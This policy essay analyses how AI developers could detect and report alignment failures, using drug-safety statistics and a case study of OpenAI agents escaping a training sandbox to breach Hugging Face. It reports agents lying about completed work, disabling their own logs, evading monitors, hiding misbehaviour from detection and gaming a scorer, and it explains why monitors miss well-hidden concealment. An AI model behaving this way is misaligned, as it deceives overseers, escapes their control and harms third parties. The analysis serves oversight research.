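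The calculation also ignores sessions in which the model behaved well. The ratio of 20 might come from a concealing model that hides something in 20% of the sessions its developer checks, compared with 1% for an ordinary model. If the developer found three concealments in ten independent sessions, the seven clean ones would reduce the probability that the model is the concealing kind from 89% to about 64%. If it found three in 100 sessions, the probability would fall below one in 100 million, because a concealing model should have produced about 20. A report of three concealments is therefore hard to interpret without the number of sessions checked. Even a result of three in 100 would let the regulator rule out only a model that conceals things often, since a model that did so only when the stakes were high could produce the same result.

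Under a test like the one in *Basic*, even a 2% chance of systematic concealment might justify a report if enough is at stake. That chance would be alarming in a model that checks the safety of its successors, but much less so in one that suggests recipes.

### Three hard cases

**One lie about a finished task.** Suppose an agent tells its user that it ran software tests when it had skipped them. A regulator would learn very little from this lie. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had already reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena note. If ordinary models often do this, a systematic concealer might be only 1.5 times as likely to tell the lie as an ordinary model, and the probability that the agent is a systematic concealer would rise from 0.1% to 0.15%.

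The lie would usually be immaterial, then, but that depends on the task. If the skipped tests were meant to show whether a new model was safe to release, the developer might have released it on false evidence. In that case the lie would be material even if the agent was merely lazy, because the regulator's view of the new model would also have depended on those tests.

Suppose an agent switches off the record of its own actions for an hour without being told to, and nothing else appears to go wrong. ABC News has reported a similar case, in which OpenAI said its agents disabled their own monitoring. The hypothetical agent might have done this only to free disk space, and if it acted openly, California's deception trigger probably wouldn't apply.

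The case for reporting this is much stronger. The log would have been the best evidence of what the agent did next, so the developer can't decide against reporting just because it knows of no harm. A regulator would want to know what the agent could reach during that hour, whether other records cover the gap, and why an agent had permission to switch off its own log. If the agent had no internet access and a second log recorded everything, the regulator would learn much less from the event. Otherwise the event would probably be material, even on its own.

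Suppose a developer finds 100 cases in which a model claimed to have read a document more carefully than it had. No single case matters. But if the cases were independent, and each was only 1.1 times as likely to come from a systematic concealer as from another model, together they would raise the probability that the model is a systematic concealer from 0.1% to 93%. If all 100 came from one habit, such as a tendency to sound thorough that the model picked up in training, the probability would barely change.

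Nobody can estimate these ratios precisely enough to choose between the two answers. A model with something serious to hide might avoid careless lies that could expose it. If that made each lie slightly less likely from such a model, with a ratio of 0.95, the same 100 cases would lower the probability to about 0.0006%.

A materiality test therefore works fairly well for the disabled log but badly for the hundred lies. A developer that asked only whether the latest lie was important would never report any of them. To interpret the lies, the regulator would need to know how many conversations the developer searched, how often older models told similar lies and whether the rate had changed.

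### Should concealment count?

In accounting, trying to disguise a small error can be evidence that the error is material. Similarly, a model that breaks a rule and then alters a log has behaved as though its developer would object, which is more worrying than breaking the rule alone.

Concealment also weakens other evidence. In the example above, clean sessions were reassuring because the developer would have caught a concealing model in 20% of the sessions it checked. If the model had learned to hide its actions better, the developer might catch it in only 1% of them. That is the same rate as for an ordinary model, so a clean session would provide no reassurance. A single successful concealment can therefore affect how a regulator interprets months of apparently good behaviour.

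But the analogy with accounting is imperfect. Accountants can usually assume that a manager who disguised a figure understood what it meant, but a model may produce a false explanation because its training data contained many like it or because it misunderstood the task. For example, Claude Mythos 5's talk of a simulation weakened monitoring, apparently unintentionally.

California's deception trigger requires concealment, but a reporting test should treat it as an aggravating factor instead, because an agent that openly disables a safeguard can be just as dangerous. Developers should judge concealment mainly by its effect. They can often establish that a model's action reduced what its overseers could see, and leave the question of intent for the investigation. They should not treat the absence of known concealment as strong evidence of safety, because they would not find the most successful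 concealment.

### Vagueness, delay and missing knowledge

The investor test is vague, but companies can consult decades of court decisions and watch how share prices respond to news. Nobody has a comparable record of what changes a competent AI regulator's mind. Without one, two honest developers could disagree about whether the disabled log is material, and a dishonest developer could hire an expert to call it routine.

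Guidance could reduce this problem. Strauss and colleagues cite the SEC's 2011 cybersecurity guidance, which gave companies examples of what to discuss years before the SEC required them to report attacks on Form 8-K. Arnold and Llerena would give regulators limited power to refine the reporting rules as they learn. A regulator could publish worked examples and state, for instance, that if an agent disables monitoring without being instructed to, the event is presumed material unless another record shows what the agent did. More examples would make the test more predictable but also easier to evade, since developers would know which events were not on the list.

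Delay is a more serious objection. As under New York's law and Item 1.05, a developer could gain time by putting off its decision, and it would have a good excuse after an alignment failure because an agent's reasoning may take weeks to study. For cases where quick reporting would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report later. That would also help here if the deadline for the notice ran from discovery of the event. But they would relax deadlines for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and reserve the fastest reports for a few severe cases. A delay of a few weeks may be acceptable for a small failure with no continuing danger, but it may not be if the agent is still running.

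A short notice also needs its own trigger. If developers must send one only for events that might be material, they can delay that judgement too. A factual trigger, such as the discovery that an agent has disabled monitoring, would leave less room for delay, but it would also require notices for some harmless events.

The last objection, which Arnold and Llerena raise against California's deception trigger, is that a developer may have to investigate a failure before it knows whether to report it. A test based on probability answers much of this objection, because the developer would only have to establish that the available evidence would significantly change a regulator's view, not that the model was deceptive. Evidence can do that before anyone has explained it, just as merger talks can be material before anyone knows whether the merger will happen.

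Lawmakers could also require reports of failures that "might" change a regulator's view, not only those that "would." The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a "might" standard for disclosures to investors, but a specialist office can sort through more short, confidential notices than an ordinary shareholder can. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that the law can cover more events when each report requires little work. However, the FDA's experience with uninformative reports suggests that lawmakers should not lower the standard too far.

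With either change, a developer would still not know how much a particular event should affect anyone's view. The ratio of 20 in the example was invented, and a real developer would have to estimate the ratio from its own models, with little idea of what its competitors had seen. Hoefer expects that a large body of reports could eventually show which events look alarming in tests but rarely lead towards harm. Until someone collects those reports, developers would have to guess the ratio that determines whether they must report.

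## Can alignment failures be counted like side effects?

Drug regulators collect many reports and check whether a harm turns up more often than expected, so they seldom have to decide how much one report should change their view. An AI developer could treat small alignment failures, such as the hundred lies, the same way. The developer has an advantage over a drug regulator because its logs can show how many sessions went well, but a model, unlike a drug, may hide its failures.

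### Matching the parts

A model version replaces the drug, and a session or task replaces the patient. The reaction becomes a coded behaviour, meaning one that fits a written definition. The reporter can be an automated monitor, an employee, an outside evaluator or a user.

| Drug safety | AI equivalent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Model version | Developers change a model's instructions and tools without renaming it |
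| Patient | Session or task | One user can start thousands of sessions |
| Reaction | Coded behaviour, such as altering a log | Developers have no shared list of definitions |
| Reporter | Monitor, employee, evaluator or user | A developer can replace its monitor overnight |

Drug regulators can pool doctors' reports because they translate the reports into standard medical terms. AI developers each use their own terms for failures. Researchers at Anthropic describe cases such as an agent altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. OpenAI's researchers track 20 behaviours in ChatGPT, including lying about tools but not evading a monitor. A regulator could not simply add the two companies' counts together.

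An automated monitor can check every session but may miss a behaviour it wasn't designed to find, which a person might notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents in general, which people may notice more easily than a well-hidden lie.

### What developers have published

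Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI report the most detailed rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. Another model graded the last reply in each conversation against a fixed definition of each behaviour. The table gives some of the results for two versions.

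| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools (misstating or inventing a tool's results) | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search) | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts (stating something its own reasoning indicates is untrue) | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 259.1 |
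| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 17.6 |

Chance cannot explain the rise in lying about tools. GPT-5.2's rate is based on about 130 cases in roughly 200,000 conversations. At that rate, the roughly 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 should have produced about 455 cases, but the grader found about 1,450.

It is less clear that the new model itself was the cause. For earlier versions, rates often varied more from week to week within a version than from one version to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. The sample leaves out business accounts, employees and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so it provides little evidence about the long agentic tasks in which evading oversight is most likely.

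OpenAI has published a rougher figure for its internal coding agents. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions in about five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the rate of moderate alerts was at most five per 100,000 sessions. Many of those alerts came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents, so the rate in ordinary work was lower.

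The research organisation Transluce found far higher rates in a public dataset. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), it had a model judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public dataset, the judge found severe monitor evasion, such as merging code without the required review, in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions. It found severe overselling, meaning false or exaggerated claims of success, in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the same judge found rates of 0.0% and 0.1%.

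A rate of 1.9% is 1,900 per 100,000, or nearly 400 times the upper figure for OpenAI's agents. The definitions, monitors and tasks all differed, so this does not mean the agents in the public dataset are 400 times worse. Even when one judge applied one definition, the two sets of sessions gave very different results. The denominator may be part of the reason, because an agent can evade a review only if the session requires one, and many coding sessions do not. Counting only sessions with a rule the agent could break would measure exposure better than counting all sessions.

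Some disclosures have no denominator. In a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes "rare" cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and "very rare" cases involving the permissions of other agents it had launched. These descriptions are honest, but readers can't use them to tell whether the next version is better.

### Research on pooling AI reports

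In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether individual complaints can reveal a group that a system harms unusually often. They divide each group's share of the reports by its share of the people exposed. If young men make up 10% of the people who received a vaccine but 30% of those reporting a side effect, the ratio is 3. The tests are sequential, so an analyst can check after every report, and they use a stricter threshold to allow for testing many groups at once.

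The researchers first applied the tests to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, out of 29 groups defined by age and sex. The alarm would have come after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the test and on how large an excess it required. However, the researchers ran the tests in hindsight and already knew which side effect to look for.

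For their second, harder dataset, they simulated complaints from people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage, to see which of 115 groups had unusually many refusals among financially healthy applicants. The method they judged the best compromise needed an average of about 400 to 640 reports when testing for a ratio above 1.2, and about 4,600 to 16,400 when testing for a ratio above 1.8.

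The results also depended on who complained. When applicants in worse financial health complained most, the first group flagged by a faster test set to a ratio of 1.6 had, on average, a true rate only 5% above that of the whole population. A group's large share of reports indicates more harm only if the group is not much more likely than others to report the same harm. Suppose a group sends at most 1.25 times as many reports as average for the same amount of harm. If its share of reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

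For alignment failures, the groups could be model versions or kinds of task, and analysts would ask which sessions the monitor reads most carefully instead of who complains.

A related proposal, first made in 2025, would collect such reports from the public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which people affected by a specific AI system report their own experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. Its main example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and even encourage some to stop taking medication. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

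That informal system worked partly because the flattery was funny and easy to share. Reddit users were also describing people who had developed delusions over long periods of using ChatGPT, but those accounts did not produce a similar response. A formal system could find problems that never go viral. A developer running it could act on the reports directly but might also ignore them. An outside body would be more independent but would know little beyond the reports.

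Users are well placed to report flattery and some false claims, but they are much less likely to notice that an agent has disabled a log inside the company that built it. Reports from the public could therefore supplement monitoring but not replace it.

Two other papers from 2026 address how to interpret a rising count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of recorded incidents can grow because people report more of them, because people use AI more, or because each use has become more dangerous. It proposes that analysts start with a precise question of the form "among these subjects exposed in this way, how many harmful events occur per period?" and then estimate the trends in harm and exposure separately.

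The analysts put each risk into one of four categories. A risk is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is not falling, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is not. It is "concentrating" if use is falling but harm per use is not, and "receding" if neither use nor harm per use is growing. The analysts do not classify a risk if the evidence is too thin, for example because plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

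Their case study shows that the measured rise in harm depends heavily on the unit counted. They searched a public database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, so most of the estimated cases must come from entries that cover many conversations at once. The rise from 2024 to 2025 was sixfold when counted in entries and at least 5,000-fold when counted in estimated cases.

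Health agencies can declare which phase an epidemic has reached even when their data are poor. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI harms in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They define six phases: no evidence of harm, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, common and uncontrolled, common but controlled, and rare and controlled. Before assigning a phase, they correct the incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention.

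They tested this on self-driving cars, because California makes companies report collisions and the miles their cars drive. Between July 2014 and February 2025, a public database recorded 75 incidents, too few for a statistical model to identify the phase reliably. They concluded that experts should decide, using the model as one source of evidence. That seems right, and it is similar to how drug-safety assessors treat a statistical flag. For deepfakes there is no equivalent of miles driven, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This measures programmers' interest in the tools and may be a poor guide to how many fake videos people make.

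Both papers draw mainly on news reports, and a small failure inside an AI company seldom makes the news. Their methods would be more useful if developers themselves supplied the failure counts and exposure data.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose a developer's monitor flagged 40 concealments in 2,000,000 sessions with an old model version, and 18 in 300,000 sessions with a new one. The old rate was two per 100,000. If nothing had changed, the new version should have produced about six:

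300,000 × 40 / 2,000,000 = 6

The observed rate is three times the expected one. If concealments occur independently at the old rate, 18 or more would arise by chance about 6 times in 100,000. The old rate is an estimate from only 40 cases, and allowing for this raises the probability to about 3 in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old is about 1.7 to 5.2. A developer that checked repeatedly would need a stricter limit, but the result would still exceed the limit in the sequential test that investigators use for vaccines, where it would score 7.8 and the limit is about 3.5.

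The developer can compare rates directly because it knows how many sessions there were. A regulator that received only reports would have to use disproportionality, which could miss the problem. If every other kind of failure had also tripled in the new version, concealments would make up the same share of its reports as before, and the model would look normal.

Given these figures, the developer should investigate, but it should not yet conclude that the new version conceals more, because two other explanations would produce the same numbers.

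### When the monitor changes

Suppose the old monitor caught 30% of concealments, and the developer replaced it with one that catches 90% when it released the new version. The true numbers would then be:

Old version: 40 / 0.30 ≈ 133 concealments in 2,000,000 sessions, or 6.7 per 100,000

New version: 18 / 0.90 = 20 concealments in 300,000 sessions, or 6.7 per 100,000

The model has not changed at all. The whole increase comes from the monitor.

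A change this large is realistic. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Claude Mythos 5's actions once it could no longer read the model's reasoning. Developers also extend monitoring to new kinds of work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding monitoring to most internal use of the company's frontier agents. That expansion would probably increase the number of flags even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

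A gap in monitoring has the opposite effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month period in which classifiers for chemical and biological weapons did not run on those chats. The classifiers look for misuse, not alignment failures, but the same statistical problem applies to both. The chats produced no flags because nothing was checking them, so a developer that counted them as exposure would make its models look safer than they were. The denominator should include only sessions that a working monitor examined.

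When a developer changes monitors, the best remedy is to run the new monitor on stored sessions from the old model version. In the example, it would flag about 120 of the 133 concealments, or six per 100,000. That matches the new version's rate, so the change of monitor explains the apparent increase. This works only if the developer has kept the old sessions, and users may have good reasons to want them deleted. A developer could instead keep using the old monitor alongside the new one. Williams and colleagues did something similar by freezing their graders' instructions before they measured each behaviour. But a frozen monitor can become worse at catching failures as models fail in new ways.

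A developer can also measure what share of failures a monitor catches by testing it on known cases. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a public set of 10,919 agent transcripts, labelled for behaviours such as cheating or deliberately underperforming. The results are very uncertain when there are few examples. If a monitor caught 15 of 50 known concealments, the estimate would be 30%, but the true rate could easily be from 19% to 44%. The 40 flags on the old version could then represent between about 90 and 210 concealments. Known cases may also be easier to catch than unknown ones, since somebody has already caught them.

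### Copies that fail together

The other explanation is that the 18 flags have one cause. Perhaps a single customer gave the new version a badly worded instruction and ran it in 18 sessions. Patients who take the same drug differ in age, genes and other illnesses, so their reactions are usually fairly independent. Copies of a model are identical, so the same broken tool or confusing instruction can make thousands of them fail at about the same time.

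If concealments always came in batches of 18, six expected flags would mean an average of a third of a batch, and at least one batch would occur by chance about 28% of the time. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as batches grow.

| Flags from each cause | Batches expected | Batches observed | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 0.006% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% |
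| 6 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| 18 | 0.33 | 1 | 28% |

Real data contain clusters like this. In the public dataset that Transluce studied, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion. A rate of 1.9% means about 95 sessions. Removing that user would leave about 50 and bring the rate closer to 1%.

A developer can reduce the problem by grouping flags that share a user, a task, an instruction or a tool, and reporting the number of groups as well as the number of flags. Drug-safety assessors remove duplicate reports for a similar reason. But a developer that wants a low count can always find something that flags have in common. At the extreme, it could count all of a model's failures as one because they come from the same training.

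Grouping can also remove useful information. Transluce suspects that the user in its study had so many cases because that user's sessions contained explicit code-review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. If so, those sessions may be better evidence of how agents treat oversight than those of users who set no rules.

Failures that share a cause can still be serious. Eighteen concealments from one instruction are good evidence that the instruction produces concealment, though only weak evidence that the new version conceals things more often in general. If another customer uses the same instruction in a million sessions, the result could be much worse than 18 unrelated lapses. The closest equivalent in drug safety is a contaminated batch, which needs an urgent response even though it is weak evidence about the drug itself.

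### Versions that last only weeks

RotaShield was in routine use for less than 11 months, a short time for a vaccine, but AI models are often replaced even sooner. OpenAI's sample of conversations with GPT-5.1 begins on 12 November 2025, and its sample for GPT-5.2 begins 29 days later. In the self-driving car data, incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. With delays that long, a developer could release and replace several versions before anyone noticed a problem with the first.

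A version that is in use only briefly also produces fewer sessions in which to observe failures. Suppose a dangerous behaviour normally occurs once in a million sessions and a new version triples that rate. In 300,000 sessions, the developer should expect 0.9 cases and has a 41% chance of finding none. Larger samples help, but they can still miss rare behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that, with 100,000 samples, a behaviour must occur about three times per 100,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

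Analysts could pool several versions from the same family to get more data, but pooling can hide a bad version. If five versions have equal use and one of them has three times the usual rate, the pooled rate rises by only 40%. It might be better to track the behaviour from one version to the next, since a new version often has the same faults as the one it replaces. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was still present in GPT-5.4 four months later.

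Another remedy, from Williams and colleagues, is to estimate the new version's failure rates before its release. They take real conversations with the previous version, delete the last reply, have the new version write its own, and grade the result. Both versions respond to the same conversations, so this also avoids confusing changes in the model with changes in what people ask.

The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools 198.2 times per 100,000 replies, close to the actual 206.8. But it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, when the true rate was 35.2. Overall it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although it did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. A developer could use it to help decide what to monitor after release, but could not safely rely on it to rule out the need for monitoring.

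People outside the company could try the same thing with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Public chats are therefore a poor substitute for a developer's own records when predicting these behaviours, which matter most here.

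### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pill, whose chemistry is the same in a trial and in a pharmacy, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A developer therefore cannot assume that the rate of concealment in its tests will match the rate in use.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but also labelled 5.4% of the real transcripts as tests. The model could therefore recognise a test when asked, but this doesn't show that it changed its behaviour. In about 27% of runs of tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

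Simulated conversations are much harder to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Agent sessions are harder to simulate, because the simulation also has to imitate files, websites and other tools. When one model invented the tools' responses, a second model picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the first model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

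The result is strong, but it comes from coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, for which the researchers had the complete code. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. A model that misbehaved only when it had an unusual opportunity, such as access to its own monitoring, could pass almost any simulation built from ordinary work.

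### Counts that fall because models hide better

Most errors in drug reporting are unrelated to how the drug behaves. For example, doctors forget to report side effects, or report them because of newspaper coverage. A model, however, can affect whether anyone finds out what it did. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it had seen "active obfuscation in rare cases" with earlier versions of the model.

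Suppose an old version of a model conceals something 100 times and the monitor catches 60 cases (60%). Over the same number of sessions, a new version does it 200 times but hides it better, so the monitor catches only 40 (20%).

Old version: 100 × 0.60 = 60 flags

New version: 200 × 0.20 = 40 flags

Flags have fallen by a third while concealments have doubled. Sequential tests would not help, because they would be set up to detect an increase in flags.

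One way to detect this is to compare two methods of finding the same failures. Suppose a monitor flags 60 concealments, and a separate team auditing the same sessions by other means finds 20, of which the monitor had flagged 12. The monitor caught 60% of the team's findings, which suggests a true total of about 60 / 0.60 = 100. If that share fell to 20% for the next version, the developer would have a warning that the monitor was missing more concealments, even if the number of flags had gone down.

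The calculation assumes that the two methods miss different things. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is more likely because employees mostly notice obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch, than because the monitor catches everything. The calculation leaves out any concealment that both methods miss.

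Developers can also look for indirect signs of failure. Researchers at OpenAI use a user's worsening mood as a clue that ChatGPT has done something wrong, even when the user reports no error. This could reveal failures that annoy or upset people, but it would probably miss a successful deception, because the user would have no reason to react.

Reading the model's reasoning is a further safeguard, because the model may state there what it is hiding. OpenAI's figures count a fact as fabricated when the reasoning contradicts the answer, so the count depends heavily on the reasoning being honest. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions. If they did, the published table would show a lower rate of fabricated facts, which would look like an improvement.

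Developers can at least avoid teaching models to hide misbehavior. Anthropic says it modified a classifier that monitors some of its training so that the model would have no incentive to evade the classifier. But a developer can create a similar pressure without training against the monitor. If it tries several versions and releases the one with the fewest flags, it will sometimes pick the version that hides misbehavior best instead of the most honest one. A legal threshold based on the number of flags would strengthen that pressure, because the developer would also have to file the fewest reports for the version that hides best.

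## What would each test have said before the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI staff noticed their agents breaking rules three times in the six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The case is therefore a fair way to evaluate the tests, as long as each one uses only what someone at OpenAI knew at the time.

### What OpenAI noticed and decided

The main record of the breach is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI trained and tested its agents in closed environments, where they could fetch approved software from an internal service. On 12 May an agent used that service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own.

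| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to the board and to a hacking test called ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
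| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the software service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with new restrictions |
| 7 July | No new alert | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice |
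| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The investigation continued | Took responsibility in public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

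The evidence about what staff knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. Their investigation also covered only a short period, which Mission Local gives as 26 June to 13 July and Forlini as 7 to 13 July. Both ranges exclude the sighting in late May.

Knowledge inside the company was also scattered. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it on 27 June, but in early July the leaders of incident response did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff of 27 June had heard about the May sighting. The results below assume that someone had combined all this information, so they may make every test look better than it would have in practice.

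| Test | Late May | 27 June | 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's deception trigger | Not met | Not met | Probably not met |
| Probability against magnitude, for a safety regulator | Probably material | Material | Material |
| Serious, unexpected and suspected | Not serious | Seriousness doubtful | Met |
| Count against a baseline | One event, so no pattern | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |

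### SB 53's deception trigger

Nobody had been hurt, so only the deception clause of California's SB 53 could have required a report. In late May the team knew agents had got around a restriction, but it had no evidence that the agents had deceived anyone. They had built the message board with credentials OpenAI had given them. In June they scanned a network, which is intrusive but not obviously deceptive.

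The best argument for a report is that on 5 July responders found an administrator account no employee had authorised. A lawyer could call that a deceptive technique for subverting OpenAI's controls. But OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and as far as responders knew, the damage had not spread beyond one internal service.

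KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the statute as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading would exclude the June and July events, but the exemption covers only tests designed to provoke deception. The late-May sighting didn't come from ExploitGym in any case.

The evidence that the agents had falsified their logs emerged only in August. METR and Redwood also told Forlini that the motive for the break-in differed from the usual account. They said the agents already knew how to produce answers to the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

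OpenAI's review makes this evidence less decisive. It found that none of the tampering it observed had changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, and it found little sign that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers. If the agents deceived only a scorer, a developer could argue that they had not subverted its monitoring. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood also found the agents evading automated security checks at both companies, which is closer to what the clause describes.

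None of this was available in time to help. The state's finding that the breach fell below SB 53's threshold is disputable, but it is hard to argue that any of the three warnings met that threshold.

### Probability against magnitude

An investor would have had little reason to care about a message board inside OpenAI, but a safety regulator would have had more. If materiality depends on what would change a regulator's view, even the late-May sighting was probably material. The chance that it would lead to a serious attack was low, but a regulator would have known almost nothing about an unreleased research model. Learning that agents in training were getting around network limits and leaving each other messages would therefore have added a lot to the total mix of information.

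By 27 June both the probability and the magnitude were higher. The agents had used the board to move around the network, and they were taking a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off. A model that strays while practising cyberattacks can do much more damage than one that strays while filling in a spreadsheet, because it already has the tools and instructions for an attack. On 5 July responders had evidence of an actual compromise, which made the incident clearly material.

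The same reasoning applies to the decision to let the test continue. To use invented figures, suppose that halting ExploitGym would have cost OpenAI $200,000 in lost work, and that a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. Halting is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a break-in is greater than:

$200,000 / $20,000,000 = 1%

On these figures, the staff should have stopped the test if they saw at least a 1% chance that doing so would prevent harm. An on-call engineer may see the choice differently, because stopping the test would certainly lose colleagues' work, while a break-in is unlikely and would mostly harm somebody else.

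The result depends on both the 1% threshold and staff's estimate of the chance of a break-in. If a break-in would cost $2 million, that chance would have to be at least 10% to justify stopping the work. The materiality test is fairly clear on whether to tell a regulator, because a short confidential notice costs little, but less clear on whether to stop the work.

### Serious, unexpected and suspected

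Two of the three drug criteria are easy to apply here. The link between the product and the event was much more than suspected, since responders had traced the activity to OpenAI's agents. The behaviour was also unexpected in the regulatory sense, because no OpenAI equivalent of an investigator's brochure listed it for this model.

Similar behaviour in other models would not have changed that. In April a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and KQED reports that it did so and then went further than asked. People in the field could therefore anticipate an escape, but a drug reaction that people anticipate still counts as unexpected if the drug's own brochure doesn't list it.

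Seriousness is harder because it depends on outcomes. Nothing in late May resembled an injury, and the possibility of a worse event does not make an event serious, so OpenAI would have left the sighting for a periodic report. By 5 July, OpenAI had lost control of an internal service and had to take it offline. This is reasonably equivalent to a patient needing treatment to prevent a grave outcome, which is enough to make a drug reaction serious.

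The problem with borrowing this criterion is that how serious an event looks depends on how staff responded to it. The on-call staff let the test run after the alert of 27 June, so the event looks minor, but if they had halted the test to prevent harm, that would have been evidence that the event was serious. A drug trial's investigators can overrule a company that considers an event minor, but at OpenAI the people who judged the danger worked for the company that would have had to report it.

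### Counting three events

The late-May sighting, the June alert and the July outage were three related events in about six weeks. Whether that is a lot depends on the baseline rate. If OpenAI normally noticed one such event every ten months, it should have expected 0.15 in a month and a half, and three or more would occur by chance about 5 times in 10,000, assuming the events were independent. If it normally noticed one a month, it should have expected 1.5, and three or more would occur by chance about 19 times in 100.

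On 27 June the count was two in about a month. The probability of a count at least that high is about 5 in 1,000 under the lower baseline and 26 in 100 under the higher one. Under the lower baseline, OpenAI would therefore have had a fairly strong statistical flag two weeks before the first compromise of Hugging Face.

These figures overstate the pattern. The six weeks start with the first event, so that event was certain to be included, and the calculation should measure only how often two more would follow. The June alert and the July outage were also part of the same episode. OpenAI found that the agents' activity on the software service had continued after the alert until it brought the service down. If those two events are counted as one, only one new episode followed the one in May.

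| How to count the events | Chance if the baseline is one in ten months | Chance if the baseline is one a month |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more in six weeks | 0.05% | 19% |
| Two or more in the six weeks after the first | 1% | 44% |
| One or more in the six weeks after the first, with June and July as one episode | 14% | 78% |

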